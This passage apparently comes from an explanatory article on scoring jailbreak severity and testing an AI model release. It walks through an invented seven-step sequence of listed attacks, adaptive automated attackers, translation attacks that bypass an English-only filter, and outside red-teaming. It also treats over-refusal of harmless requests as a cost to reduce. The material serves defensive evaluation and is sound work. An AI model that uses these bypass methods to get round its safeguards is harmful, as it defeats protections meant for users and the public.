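If a jailbreak offers nothing that existing tools don't already provide, scoring stops and the jailbreak ranks at 0. Anthropic gives the example of jailbreaking a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would rank at 0 today because every scanner detects it.

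By the same rule, the finding that led to the suspension would rank at 0 if Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct. That ranking makes sense as a measure of immediate harm, but a government may also care about a harmless bypass because it is evidence that the safeguards can fail on something worse. The draft lets assessors raise a jailbreak's level if they think the scores understate the risk. It would be more useful if it also required them to try the technique on harder tasks before giving it a 0.

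### A testing sequence for one release

Suppose that a company wants to replace version 1 of an assistant with version 2. All the numbers here are invented.

1. The company writes down the exact configuration it plans to release, filters included, and decides which failures would delay the release. It chooses thresholds for narrow and universal jailbreaks and for refusals of harmless requests.

2. It sends 1,000 listed attacks and 1,000 harmless requests to both versions. As in the example above, 25 attacks work only on version 2. Twenty of these turn out to be translations, and the company finds that the new filter handles only English. It repairs the filter and sends everything again.

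3. An automated attacker pursues 200 new goals, with up to 50 attempts at each. It achieves 30 goals, or 15%. The same attacker without feedback achieves 14, or 7%. Both results matter, since the 7% is open to anybody patient enough to keep trying.

4. The company trains version 2 on the successful attacks. When it replays the 30 successes, only one works. When it runs the adaptive attacker again from scratch, however, the attacker achieves 18 goals. The company should report this 9%, because the replay tests only attacks that the model has already seen.

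5. It resends the harmless requests and finds that refusals have risen from 2% to 4%. At a million harmless requests a day, that is 20,000 more refusals, so the company loosens the filter for the least dangerous subjects.

6. Outside experts attack the finished product for 600 hours, with the filters on, and look especially for universal jailbreaks. They find none, which is compatible with a rate of one per 200 hours. They also find two narrow jailbreaks. The company tries both on harder tasks, ranks their severity and applies the thresholds from the first step.

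7. Any repair at this stage changes the product again. The company therefore reruns the lists and a shorter adaptive attack on the exact version it will release.

After the release, outside researchers and the company's own monitoring find new attacks. The company adds one or two texts from each new family of attacks to its list and holds some of the families back from training. It then tests version 3 on both the families used in training and those held back, and runs the adaptive attacker against it from scratch.
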